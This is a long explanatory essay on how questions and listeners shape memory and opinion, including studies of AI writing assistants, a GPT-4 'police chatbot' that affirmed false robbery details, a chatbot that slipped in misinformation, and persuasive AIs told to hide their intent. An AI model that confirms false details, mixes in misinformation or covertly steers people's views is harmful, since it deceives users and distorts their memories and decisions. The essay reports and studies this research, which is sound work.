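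Some evidence still supports the memory accounts. In an experiment by Alexander Todorov, explicitly telling people to suit their description to the listener stopped their impressions of the person from shifting, but their memories shifted anyway. In the 2008 study, however, such an instruction removed the memory bias too. In 2024 Wagner and colleagues reported that how easily information comes to mind also matters. Most likely, writing the description makes one version of Michael easier to recall, and trust in the listener determines whether people rely on it.

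The size of these effects is uncertain. The Cologne experiments had about 16 students in each condition, and their main effects ran from 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations. Croyle and Cooper's essay experiment also combined small groups with a very large effect, and the large retest did not reproduce its finding about free choice. The basic saying-is-believing effect has broader support, since researchers have found it in several countries and with filmed behaviour as well as written essays. The evidence on when it disappears comes largely from a few overlapping teams.

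### Typing to a listener

Most of these participants wrote to someone they couldn't see, so the standard procedure already resembles an email. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (2025) compares typing with talking. Seventy students at Tianjin Normal University each described people to a listener twice, once by typing on a computer and once face to face, sitting half a metre apart. The listener, who worked for the experimenters, could not speak during the face-to-face description but could show agreement or disagreement through expressions and gestures. Half the students had a listener who liked the people they described, and the rest had one who disliked them.

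The listener's attitude strongly affected recall in both settings. When the listener disliked the person, recall was further from neutral after typing (2.10 points) than after talking (0.78). When the listener approved of the person, recall was further from neutral after talking (3.17) than after typing (1.76). The researchers conclude that online communication favours negative information, because people who can't see each other feel less bound by social norms.

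The numbers also fit a simpler description, in which typing seems to have made memories more negative overall without weakening the listener's influence. The researchers measured distance from neutral, and the overall averages imply that most people's recall fell on the listener's side. Adding the two distances therefore gives a rough estimate of how much the listener's attitude mattered, which was 3.86 points online and 3.95 face to face.

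Even the negative shift may not be due to the medium. Students about to talk face to face learned that they and the listener would later rate their impressions of each other, which would make anyone more polite. Students about to type learned that they would have no further contact with the listener. Only the face-to-face listener could nod or frown. The online listener was also not really anonymous, because the experimenter had introduced the pair at the start. Questionnaire answers about closeness and shared reality did not explain the difference between the settings.

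The effect looks less dependable when people write to a group online. Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, had 57 Japanese students read mixed reviews of a laptop and type a message about it to six other students who liked or disliked it. Participants slanted their messages only if they saw the six as a close-knit group and trusted its judgment of the laptop. Their own impressions of the laptop then moved in the same direction, but the study found no effect on their memory of the reviews. The coders agreed less about recall than about the other measures, which may have hidden a small effect on memory. The analysis included only 51 people, so the finding that slanting depended on both trust and closeness also needs a larger test.

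Strangers can develop a sense of shared reality in a live chat. Higgins et al. describe a study in which pairs who had just met online discussed ambiguous pictures. Those who felt more strongly that they shared their partner's thoughts also trusted the partner more and felt more certain of what the pictures showed. The researchers did not assign anyone to feel this way, so the certainty could have come first. Still, a chat, including one with an AI, offers constant small signs of agreement that the standard procedure lacks.

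### What an AI listener would need

For Dana's phrase to affect her memory in this way, she would have to infer the AI's attitude. The AI could reveal it by answering "that sounds exhausting", or by asking only about the drawbacks of staying. Questions alone can reveal an attitude, since students in the interview experiment by Swann and colleagues could tell that leading questions were biased when they heard them without the answers. But people may misread it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment that sorted changes of belief by the AI's stance, and then by the stance participants thought it had taken. In 21.0% of cases people switched to the side of an AI that had opposed them, and in 19.3% they moved away from the AI's stance, sometimes when it had agreed with them. The AI's replies in that experiment made claims, and its stance would presumably be harder to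 judge from questions alone.

A subtle sign of the listener's attitude might have more influence than an open one. Experimenters mention the attitude offhand because people may correct for it if they see it as pressure. By the same reasoning, an AI that said "I think you should leave" might bias Dana's memory less than one that just seemed sympathetic.

People would also have to value the AI's agreement, and its expertise may not be enough to make them do so. Echterhoff and colleagues describe an experiment in which students assessed an employee for either a temporary worker who was also a student or a member of the company's board. They suited their words to both, but only the fellow student biased their memories, even though the board member knew more about judging staff. Students trusted the fellow student more and felt more willing to be close to them. If people regard an AI as a knowledgeable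 outsider, they may likewise suit their words to it without biasing their memories. Many of Tomaino's participants said that an AI has no real opinions, so they would have had little reason to think they shared one with it.

However, outsiders can also influence what speakers remember. In experiments that Echterhoff and two colleagues published in 2017, German students described someone to a Turkish listener. Their memories became more biased if they actually produced the description, if the person they described was also Turkish, which made the listener seem better placed to judge, and if three listeners shared a view instead of one listener holding it. When all three conditions were met, the bias was as large as with a German listener. An AI might meet similar conditions. Dana writes to it, she may think it knows a lot about careers, and she may treat its view as a summary of what many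 people think, though comparing that to agreement among three listeners is a guess.

An AI can also tell people that they have made themselves clear, much as people in Cologne were told that Armin had recognised Michael. Many chatbots do this after nearly every message. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) concerns a more extreme case, a chatbot that affirmed witnesses' false answers. In Cologne, the effect disappeared when people heard that the listener had failed to recognise Michael, and a chatbot that always says it understands would never give people such news.

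Dana's motives also matter. If she complains about her evenings because she wants a strongly worded resignation letter, she is closer to the people who exaggerated for money, and her memory should be less affected. She is more at risk if she is trying to work out what the job is really like. Kopietz and colleagues made some participants doubt their judgment of other people. Those participants fitted their descriptions more closely to the listener, and only their memories shifted to match what they had said. People who bring a hard decision to an AI often feel the same kind of doubt.

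### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have used an AI as the listener and then tested the speaker's memory. The standard procedure would need few changes. Participants would read the essay about Michael and describe him in a chat. One language model would write all the replies from the same script, but half the participants would believe they were writing to a person. All of them would learn from an offhand remark that the listener liked or disliked Michael, and the listener would ask only, "How would you describe him?" Another group would expect to answer but never get the chance. Ten minutes after writing, participants would learn whether the listener had recognised Michael. They would then try to reproduce the essay from memory, and try again two weeks later.

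The accounts make different predictions. If writing a slanted description is enough to cause the bias, people who slant their descriptions equally should be equally biased, whether they believe the listener is an AI or a person. If shared reality drives the effect, the bias should increase with participants' trust in the listener and disappear when the AI fails to recognise Michael. If the bias appeared with a human listener but not with an AI, that would remove much of the worry about Dana's phrase.

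A second version would replace the offhand remark with questions that imply the listener's attitude, such as "What makes him so hard to work with?" This version has to be separate because such a question also asks for unflattering material, which would slant the answer even if the participant had no interest in the listener. If recall were more biased in this version than in the first, the difference would suggest that asking for unflattering material had added to the bias.

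Researchers could also have people describe someone to two listeners with opposite attitudes, one a person and the other an AI. Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022) used a similar design in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*. Speakers suited their words to each listener in turn, but their memories shifted only towards the attitude of the listener with whom they had created a shared reality. In the new experiment, the direction of the shift would show whether the person's or the AI's agreement had affected memory. The samples should be much larger than in Cologne. If an AI produced an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a simple comparison between two groups would need about 175 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

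### When the AI supplies the words

The closest evidence involving AI comes from writing assistants, which suggest how to continue a sentence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, according to 500 independent judges, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards.

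In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) confirmed the change in attitudes in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and whether felons should vote (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did (Digital Watch, *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*). Janis and King similarly found that improvising a speech changed attitudes more than listening to one. The researchers' explanation is also similar to theirs. They suggest that people in effect write the biased view themselves, and writing it changes what they think.

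This explanation doesn't fit well with a finding reported in Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, that attitudes moved by about half a point on a five-point scale even when people did not accept the suggested text. If so, perhaps people were influenced just by seeing the AI's ideas while they were looking for their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this could happen. Writers with an AI assistant spent less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on judging and developing the ideas it suggested.

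A question leaves the person to supply the content. Asked "What is staying costing you?", Dana draws the dinners and the evening course from her own memory. The assistant would instead suggest "My job leaves me no time for", and she would decide whether to finish the sentence. The experiments show that an AI can change people's attitudes while they write their own text, and that most of them may not notice. They don't show that it could do so without supplying any of the content, because its suggestions always supplied some. The experiments also differ from the saying-is-believing studies, in which people knew what their listener thought and wrote to suit it. The assistant was not the reader of the post, and most users didn't notice that it favored one side.

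Some questions come close to suggestions. If an AI asks "Is it the long hours, or the way your manager treats you?", Dana can answer by picking one of its ideas. She can also adopt its ideas by approving a summary or choosing a ready-made reply. The writing experiments apply more directly to these cases than to open questions. To find out how much the supplied content matters, researchers could give one group the half-finished sentence, ask another an equally one-sided open question, and compare both with people who write alone.

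## An AI police interviewer and false memories

A question can also supply information by taking it for granted. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses test this by showing people a film, asking questions about it, and later comparing what people remember with what the film contains.

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students films of traffic accidents and varied one verb in a question about speed. Students asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other gave an average estimate of 40.8 miles an hour. With "hit" the average was 34.0, and with "contacted" it was 31.8. The verb might have changed what students remembered, or it might only have swayed those who were unsure whether to say 30 or 40. To find out, the researchers showed another 150 students a crash and asked a week later whether they had seen broken glass, though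 there was none in the film. Of the 50 students who had answered the "smashed" question, 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had answered the "hit" question and 6 of the 50 who had not estimated a speed. This suggests that the verb had affected the memory as well as the estimate.

The result is less secure than its fame implies. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg write in *Assessing the role of elaboration and pragmatics in a classic framing effect* that the finding about speed "has proven difficult to replicate". FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, a database of replications, lists only one attempt, which used a collision in sport and found no effect of wording. In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, Zwaan describes a large international replication that is now under way.

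There is better support for a broader finding, the misinformation effect, which is the tendency for misleading information after an event to alter people's memory of it. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues repeated another of Loftus's early experiments online. In *The misinformation effect*, they note that psychologists regard the effect as robust but still debate its causes. The main experiment with an AI interviewer relies on this effect, because the interviewer's questions introduced false details.

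### Five false details about a robbery

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), by Samantha Chan and colleagues, is an early study that used OpenAI's GPT-4. Two hundred people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a shop, then played Pac-Man for a few minutes. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 50. One group was not questioned. Another answered 25 yes-or-no questions in a survey. The other two answered the same questions in a chat with what the researchers called an AI police chatbot. For one of these groups, the chatbot followed a script and went on to the next question after each answer. For the other, GPT-4 also commented on the answers.

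Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", but in the video the robbers arrive on foot. Although the question doesn't favour yes or no about the camera, either answer accepts that the robbers had a car. To reject the car, the witness would have to correct the police instead of answering, and the survey gave no way to do that. A witness who is trying to picture a camera is also unlikely to be checking how the robbers arrived.

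The other four questions worked the same way. They mentioned a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a robber with a tattoo while asking about something else, such as whether a customer had resisted.

After another short break, everyone answered 25 follow-up questions on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five of these asked directly about the false details, for example whether the person had seen the robbers arrive by car, and the researchers counted any answer above 4 as a false memory. None of the questions mentioned the camera again. A week later, 194 of the participants answered the same questions again.

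| Questioning after the video | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later | Confidence, same day (0 to 3) | Confidence, a week later (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, not of people, although the paper sometimes words them that way. On average, people who talked to the generative chatbot accepted 1.82 of the five details. People in the control group accepted 0.54 without being asked any misleading questions, so some errors would have happened anyway. Compared with the control group, the survey added about 11 percentage points, the scripted chatbot 16 and the generative chatbot 26.

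Chan and colleagues point out that false memories in the generative chatbot group were as common after a week as on the first day, and suggest that memories formed in a chat may be more stable. But errors in the control group had almost doubled by then, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 26 points to 16. That 16-point gap was the only difference between groups that was still statistically significant.

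The researchers think errors rose in the control and survey groups because people confused what they had seen with what they had later heard or imagined. In the control group, the follow-up test itself may have contributed. On the first day, the test included a question about whether they saw a tattoo, and a week later some may have remembered the tattoo but forgotten that it came from a question. If so, no group was free of suggestion by the time of the second test, and the 16 points understate the chatbot's effect.

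The scores for confidence in false memories are harder to interpret. On the first day, all three questioned groups scored higher than the control group, with no reliable differences among the three. A week later, the generative group scored higher than both the control and scripted groups. Confidence in true memories was about the same in every group, at 2.1 to 2.3 on the first day. The researchers calculated confidence by subtracting 4 from the person's answer, so every false memory should score at least 1. Since most of the averages are below 1, they must include zeros, presumably for false details that people did not accept. A group with more false memories would then have a higher average even if its members were no more confident in each one.

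People's trust in the AI did not predict how many false memories they formed, although trust in the listener had mattered a great deal in the experiments where students described Michael to Armin. Three of the 17 variables in the statistical model did predict false memories. People formed more of them if they had more experience of AI in general, less experience of chatbots, or more interest in crime investigations. With 17 variables, about one would pass the usual significance test by chance. The researchers had predicted effects of age, gender and education, but found none.

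### What the chatbot's replies added

The survey and the scripted chatbot both asked the misleading questions without commenting on the answers. The survey used a form, while the chatbot was presented as a police AI. The 5-point gap between the two groups was not statistically significant. The questions therefore planted false details without a language model, and there is no clear sign that they planted more when they seemed to come from an AI.

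The generative chatbot asked the same questions, so its further 10 points must come from its replies. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to call an answer "in line with the evidence" if it matched either the truth or the false detail, and often to add more details. The robbers had no car, but when one witness typed "yes" to the question about the camera, the chatbot called the answer correct and repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car. It added that the camera had probably filmed it, and praised the witness's attention to detail.

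The generative chatbot's questions were fixed, and only its comments varied. Some news coverage missed this distinction. In a summary on MIT News, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn suggests the chatbot was powerful because it could shape each question to fit earlier answers.

Research on human interviewers also suggests that affirming an answer can strengthen a false memory. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, review experiments in which people watch a video and then have to answer questions that have no true answer, such as what logo was on a suspect's shirt when the shirt was plain. Many later remember the logo they made up. In some of these studies, the interviewer either said "That's right" after an invented answer or just repeated it and said "O.K." People who heard "That's right" formed more false memories and were more confident in them.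 Only four studies made this comparison, and only one reported enough detail to calculate an effect size, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

These experiments are closer to self-persuasion than the robbery study is, because the witness invents the logo, whereas the robbery questions supplied the car. But being asked about a logo can apparently be enough to make someone remember one. Riesthuis and colleagues looked at two studies that included people who did not have to guess, and these people were also more likely to report false details from questions they had heard before than from new ones.

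The generative chatbot also contradicted at least one witness. Asked about the robber with the tattoo, this witness replied that they weren't sure any robber had one. The chatbot answered that this did not match its records, but that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The witness later reported having seen a tattoo. We can't tell from one case whether the reply caused the error. The researchers had told GPT-4 to confirm correct answers, so the reply also seems to have gone against their instructions, and the results don't separate witnesses who got such a reply from the rest. Affirmation probably accounts for much of the extra effect, but some of it may come from an apparent authority telling people they were wrong.

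This also complicates the link Chan and colleagues draw to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they already believe. A sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with the witness who doubted the tattoo.

The statistical evidence that the replies mattered is only moderate. With 50 people in each group, the generative and scripted chatbots differed by about half a false memory per person. The difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.04), but it would not have been under a stricter correction. Researchers could isolate the effect of affirmation by comparing two scripted chatbots, one that says "that's right" after every answer and one that says "thank you".

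### Later experiments

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a study by largely the same team, tested a chatbot designed to mislead people. Each of 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. They then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, or did neither. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that each of the five groups had 36 people and that the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. Afterwards, people said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the article.

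People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. According to the abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih says that increase was small enough to be due to chance. So people seem more likely to remember false information as true when they discuss it than when they read it. But this chatbot mixed false statements into the conversation, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of questions.

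In the later study, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in their memories, whereas in the robbery study, those who had talked to the generative chatbot were the most confident in their false memories. One possible reason is that the police chatbot kept telling people that the evidence supported them. The two studies also measured confidence differently, and the later one tested memory only on the same day.

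No published study appears to have repeated the robbery experiment with a newer model. The MIT Media Lab, where the team works, lists three studies in this line of research. The third is about AI-edited images and videos. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but it isn't obvious which way the result would change. The researchers wrote the questions, so the part of the effect that came from them should stay about the same. A newer model might write more convincing comments, or it might refuse to tell a witness that the evidence supports something false.

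The robbery study also had no human interviewer, so we can't tell from it whether an AI misleads witnesses more than a police officer would. *Look into my eyes*, a study of avatar interviewers, cites an experiment by Hsu and Teoh in which misleading questions reduced the accuracy of children's reports when an avatar rather than a person asked them.

An automated interviewer can improve recall when its questions are good. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), some people gave a brief account of an event ten minutes afterwards, either to a chatbot or to a person. A week later, an interviewer questioned everyone in depth. The chatbot group recalled 56.7 correct details on average, compared with 52.5 for those who had talked to a person and 38.2 for those who had given no early account. The chatbot group's recall was also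 more accurate than that of the group with no early account (88.9% against 85.2%).

In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a researcher asked children aged six to eight questions written by ChatGPT about a video they had watched. Untrained adults questioned other children. ChatGPT's questions drew out less false information in total but the same amount per question, so the advantage probably came from asking fewer questions.

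The researchers did not set the AI up to mislead in either study. The harm in the robbery study came from the false details in the questions and the instruction to confirm them. A human interviewer could have used both.

### From memories to opinions

Suppose an AI asks Dana, "When did you stop enjoying the work?" She may never have stopped, but she thinks about it and writes, "Last spring, I suppose, when I didn't get the promotion." The AI replies, "That makes sense. Losing interest after being passed over is an important sign." As in the robbery study, the AI's question contains an assumption and its reply confirms it. But Dana supplies the date and the cause herself, like the people who invented a logo.

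Part of Dana's answer is a memory. Whether she enjoyed her work last summer is a fact about the past, and an old message to a friend might show that she did. The findings about witnesses should apply fairly directly to memories like this one, which often serve as reasons for an opinion. If she comes to remember one bad month as a year of unhappiness, she will reason sensibly about her decision from a false premise.

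Dana has one advantage over the witnesses, who saw a two-and-a-half-minute video once. She has worked in the billing office for nine years. Riesthuis and colleagues describe a principle called discrepancy detection, which holds that people absorb misinformation when they fail to notice that it conflicts with what they remember, and that this is more likely when the memory is weak. If Dana took the bus to work and an AI asked where she parked, she would correct it at once. She would be less likely to object to an assumption about how long she has been unhappy or how much her manager respects her, because her impressions of these are vague.

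The comparison is weaker for Dana's conclusion that she should leave, because that conclusion is not a memory. The police chatbot claimed to have evidence about the robbery. An assistant has no records of what Dana ought to want, so its approval should carry less authority. But its approval is also harder to challenge. Anyone with the video can show that the robbers came on foot, but no recording could contradict an assistant's reply of "that makes sense."

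Even with the video, the researchers could not tell which false memories the chatbot had caused, because people in the control group made some of the same errors without it, so they could only compare groups. Comparing groups can also show that one-sided questions changed people's opinions, but it can't show which group ended up closer to the truth.

Interviewers in real cases often have no recording of what happened either. Sun and colleagues note that people who question children about suspected abuse seldom find out whether the answers were true, so they may not realise that their questions have produced false details, and have less reason to change how they ask. Developers of an AI that asks people about their opinions would have the same problem in every conversation. Users might well report that the questions had helped them work out what they really thought, but the developers would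 have no recording to check this against.

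## AI interviewers that draw out political arguments

Motivational interviewers try to draw out a client's own reasons for change and add as little as possible, whereas the questions in the robbery study introduced false details into people's memories. The American psychologist William Miller first described this kind of counselling in 1983 as a way to help problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick, a clinical psychologist in Wales. In 2024, researchers instructed GPT-4 to use it on American voters to test whether an AI could change political opinions by asking people for arguments instead of giving them any.

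### How a motivational interview works

Suppose Tom drinks four or five beers most evenings, and his doctor has sent him to a counsellor. He would quite like to cut down, but also to be left alone. If the counsellor tells him to drink less, he will probably defend his drinking, and may become more convinced that he should continue. So she tries to get Tom to argue for drinking less himself.

Once they have agreed on what to discuss, she uses four skills. She asks open questions, which Tom can't answer with a yes or no, such as "What would be different if you drank less?" She offers affirmations, which are remarks on something he has done well, such as staying sober for his sister's wedding. She uses reflections, which repeat what he said or go slightly beyond it. When Tom admits that he gets short with his children after a few beers, she might reply, "You want to be more patient with them."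 He hadn't said that, but he is likely to agree. From time to time she gives a summary, which restates several of his remarks together.

The counsellor draws out Tom's change talk, which is a client's own statements in favour of change, such as that he wants to change, that he could, or that he will. She spends less time on his sustain talk, the term for statements against change. When Tom mentions his children, she asks for an example and later includes it in her summary. When he says that beer helps him sleep, she acknowledges it and moves on. In one standard exercise, she asks him to rate how important cutting down is to him from 0 to 10. If he says four, she asks why he didn't say one, and he can answer only by giving reasons to cut down. If she had asked why he didn't say nine, he would have given reasons not to.

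Many of these questions are deliberately leading. The counsellor chooses what to ask, which answers to follow up and what to put in the summary, much as an AI steering Dana towards resigning would. The difference, if there is one, is the counsellor's purpose and what Tom has agreed to.

### Whether change talk leads to change

In 2003, the psycholinguist Paul Amrhein and colleagues analysed recorded interviews with people in treatment for drug use. Clients whose statements of commitment grew stronger during the session, especially towards the end, used drugs less over the following year. Statements that they wanted to change, or had reasons to, did not directly predict their drug use but were associated with stronger commitment.

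Those clients may have talked that way because they were already about to stop. Lisa Glynn and Theresa Moyers tested part of this explanation in 2010 with students who were worried about their drinking. Within each session, the counsellor alternated between trying to draw out change talk and not trying. The students produced more change talk when the counsellor tried, so the interviewer influences what people say, beyond any motivation they already had.

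It is less clear that the talk then causes the change. In 2014, Molly Magill and colleagues combined the results of a dozen studies. Counsellors who used the method's skills heard more change talk, but the amount of change talk did not predict what clients did later. Clients who produced more sustain talk had worse outcomes. The balance between the two also predicted outcomes, though weakly.

If these correlations are causal, avoiding ten minutes of talk about how well Tom sleeps after a beer may matter more than getting him to talk about his children. Much of an interviewer's influence could then come from the questions she doesn't ask. But sustain talk may also be a symptom, since someone who doesn't intend to stop has more to say in favour of drinking.

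### The charge that it steers people covertly

Critics of motivational interviewing object that it is a hidden form of persuasion. A client knows he is seeing a counsellor about his drinking, but he may not know that she follows up only some of his remarks. He leaves believing that he made up his own mind. If she had lectured him, he could at least have disagreed with her.

Miller and Rollnick reply that an interviewer can't implant a motive, because the method works only if the change fits something the person already values. They also say that drawing out reasons for an outcome is less appropriate the more the counsellor stands to gain from it, and inappropriate if the counsellor also has power over the client. For some decisions, such as whether to donate a kidney or have a child, they say the counsellor should deliberately stay neutral, a stance they call equipoise. The counsellor should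 then explore both sides with equal care and avoid favouring either, even by accident.

The claim about existing values is the weakest part of this reply. A person torn between two options usually has values on both sides. Tom values both patience with his children and his evenings. An interviewer who wanted him to keep drinking could also say she was only drawing out what he already cared about.

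The rule about neutrality answers the objection better, because it requires a counsellor to consider separately which direction, if any, to favour. A counsellor has good reason to favour less drinking when Tom's liver is failing. Dana's decision about her job is more like the decision about a kidney, because only she can say whether the dinners matter more than the pension. By Miller and Rollnick's own standard, an AI should ask her about both the dinners and the pension.

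Asking about both sides can also influence people. In 2015, Miller and Gary Rose reviewed research on "decisional balance", in which people list the pros and cons of changing. The exercise tended to weaken undecided people's commitment to change. They concluded that it suits a counsellor who wants to remain neutral, but not one who is trying to help someone change. So balanced questions may make Dana less inclined to resign, rather than just helping her understand what she thinks.

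The method's ethics are a poor fit for political opinions. Under the principle of equipoise, a counsellor considers before the conversation starts whether she should prefer an outcome at all. With an AI, whoever writes its instructions chooses the outcome it aims for, and may never meet the people it talks to.

### GPT-4 as a motivational interviewer

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two online experiments in May 2024. In one, 1,862 Americans gave their views on immigration. In the other, 1,819 gave their views on what schools should do about teachers who bring social and political opinions into the classroom. Each person answered three questions about the policy, had some contact with GPT-4, and answered the same questions again. GPT-4 always argued or asked questions against the person's starting view. The researchers compared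 four methods of persuasion:

| Method | Format | What GPT-4 had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | One message | Write the most persuasive case it could, without knowing anything about the reader |
| Microtargeted message | One message | Write a case for this particular reader, using their survey answers |
| Direct persuasion | Six-turn chat | Give the strongest arguments and respond to the person's replies |
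| Motivational interview | Six-turn chat | Help people convince themselves, without introducing new arguments |

In the motivational interviews, GPT-4 also received a suggested sequence of questions and reflections. It had information about the person's background but was instructed not to mention it. Two other groups read a message or had a chat about board games, and together they served as the control.

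The researchers expected the methods' effectiveness to follow the order of the table, with motivational interviewing working best. They reasoned that people who meet an unwelcome argument try to defend their view, whereas an interviewer lets them draw on their own experience to find reasons to change it. They also expected the chats to make people think harder about the issue, which many psychologists believe produces deeper attitude change.

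Neither expectation held. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The two kinds of message and the direct chat all changed attitudes by similar amounts, so six turns of conversation added little to a single message. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest method for changing both attitudes and people's willingness to vote for a candidate who held the AI's assigned position. Its effect on attitudes was statistically significant for education but not for immigration.

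Argyle and colleagues calculated that their experiments could detect differences between methods of more than about 1.5 to 2 points. The results are therefore strong evidence against a large advantage for interviewing. They are weaker evidence that interviewing is worse than arguing, because an effect that can't be distinguished from zero may also be hard to distinguish from an effect of 2.5 points.

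After chatting about education with either the interviewer or the direct persuader, people were more willing to see their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect. Neither kind of written message had this effect, and neither did the chats about immigration. The researchers suggest that the education chats had it because GPT-4 often appealed to tolerance when it discussed schools. That explanation fits the direct persuader better than the interviewer, which was not supposed to introduce arguments.

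One possible reason interviewing did so poorly is that a voter who wants fewer immigrants may have no reasons of her own for wanting more, and the AI could not offer her any. Tom, by contrast, has mixed feelings about drinking, so his counsellor has something to draw out. Self-persuasion seems to work best when people can easily think of reasons. These voters needed the reasons that were hardest for them to think of, as did the people who had to attack their own politics in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

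If that were the whole explanation, interviewing should have worked better on people with no firm view. Each experiment included roughly 80 to 100 such people in each condition, and the researchers found no significant differences between the methods within any group. But people may answer neutrally because they are torn or because they have never thought about the issue. Only those who are torn resemble counselling clients, and the survey's policy questions could not separate the two.

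The setting was also very different from counselling. Participants had not come for help with their views on immigration policy, and six turns left little time for trust to develop. GPT-4 also may not have interviewed very well. The researchers' text analysis shows that it behaved differently as an interviewer than as a persuader, but not that it had a counsellor's skill.

### Questions that barely revealed their aim

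Argyle and colleagues also analysed what GPT-4 had written. They used a program that turns each text into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. They then compressed each list to two numbers and plotted it as a point. The points for liberal and conservative aims fell in different areas for the messages and direct chats. For the motivational interviews they largely overlapped, so an interviewer wrote much the same things whether it was trying to increase support for immigration or reduce it.

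The researchers then asked a newer model, GPT-4o, to summarise the core argument of each conversation in one sentence, and plotted those summaries the same way. This time the liberal and conservative aims were distinct, while the four methods overlapped. The interviewer's aim was therefore easier to detect from a summary of its argument than from its wording.

We would expect this if an interviewer steers people by choosing which points to pursue. "What have you noticed about that in your own town?" could draw out arguments for either side. Which side it favored would depend on what "that" referred to and which part of the answer the AI asked about next.

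However, there are more mundane explanations. Reducing a list of 1,024 numbers to two discards information, so differences between the interviewers may have been lost. GPT-4o had also been asked for a core argument, so when an interviewer made none, it may have constructed one from the person's opinions as the interviewer had reflected them.

The transcripts are also hard to compare because GPT-4 always opposed the person's starting view, so an interviewer with a liberal aim was usually talking to a conservative. Any difference between the transcripts could come from the aim or from the people. An opposite-goal comparison, which gives the same questioner opposite aims and checks whether its questions or people's conclusions differ, needs similar people on both sides. The education experiment includes a small comparison of this kind, in which about a hundred people with neutral views spoke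 to the interviewer and the direction it tried to move them was chosen at random. Comparing their conversations question by question would be more informative than plotting all the transcripts together.

### Listening first, or stating facts

Campaigners use a version of the interview called deep canvassing, in which they try to persuade voters by asking non-judgmental questions, listening and exchanging personal stories, usually on the doorstep. In three field experiments reported in Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2020 paper *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, deep canvassing made voters somewhat less hostile to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. In the immigration experiment, canvassers who only made arguments had no detectable effect, but those who also exchanged stories without judging reduced hostility for at least four months.

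An AI did not reproduce this success. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in Britain with 19 language models and 707 political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 people, some of whom joined more than one, for a total of 76,977 instances of participation. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers randomly gave each AI one of eight sets of instructions. One set told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Another set, for deep canvassing, told it to draw out and listen to the person's views before presenting arguments.

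AIs with the deep-canvassing instructions changed people's minds significantly less than AIs with the plain instruction. AIs told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for AIs with the plain instruction.

The number of claims the AI made helps to explain the ranking. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. If an AI made five fewer claims because it spent turns listening to people's views, we would expect it to lose about 1.5 points, even if the listening itself did no harm. This estimate is rough because the instructions also differed in other ways. But deep canvassing may have done poorly just because its questions took up time, so its result doesn't show that questions put people off.

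Hackenburg and colleagues add that AIs may be at a particular disadvantage with such methods, for instance if people don't believe that an AI can sympathise. Exchanging stories seemed to matter in door-to-door canvassing, where a canvasser can tell a voter about her own family. An AI must either invent a family or leave out that exchange.

The AI that supplied facts also hid its purpose, so the finding doesn't show that open argument works better than hidden steering. People in the 2025 experiments could see and dispute the AI's claims, but nobody had told them why it was making them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reprints that AI's instructions, which include an order not to tell people that it is trying to persuade them. The paper also found that disclosing this intent reduced persuasion.

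When one version of GPT-4o followed the information instructions, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. A question like "What worries you about immigration?" contains no claim to check. An AI that asks questions therefore avoids this problem in a sense, but fact-checking would also offer little protection against a slanted interview.

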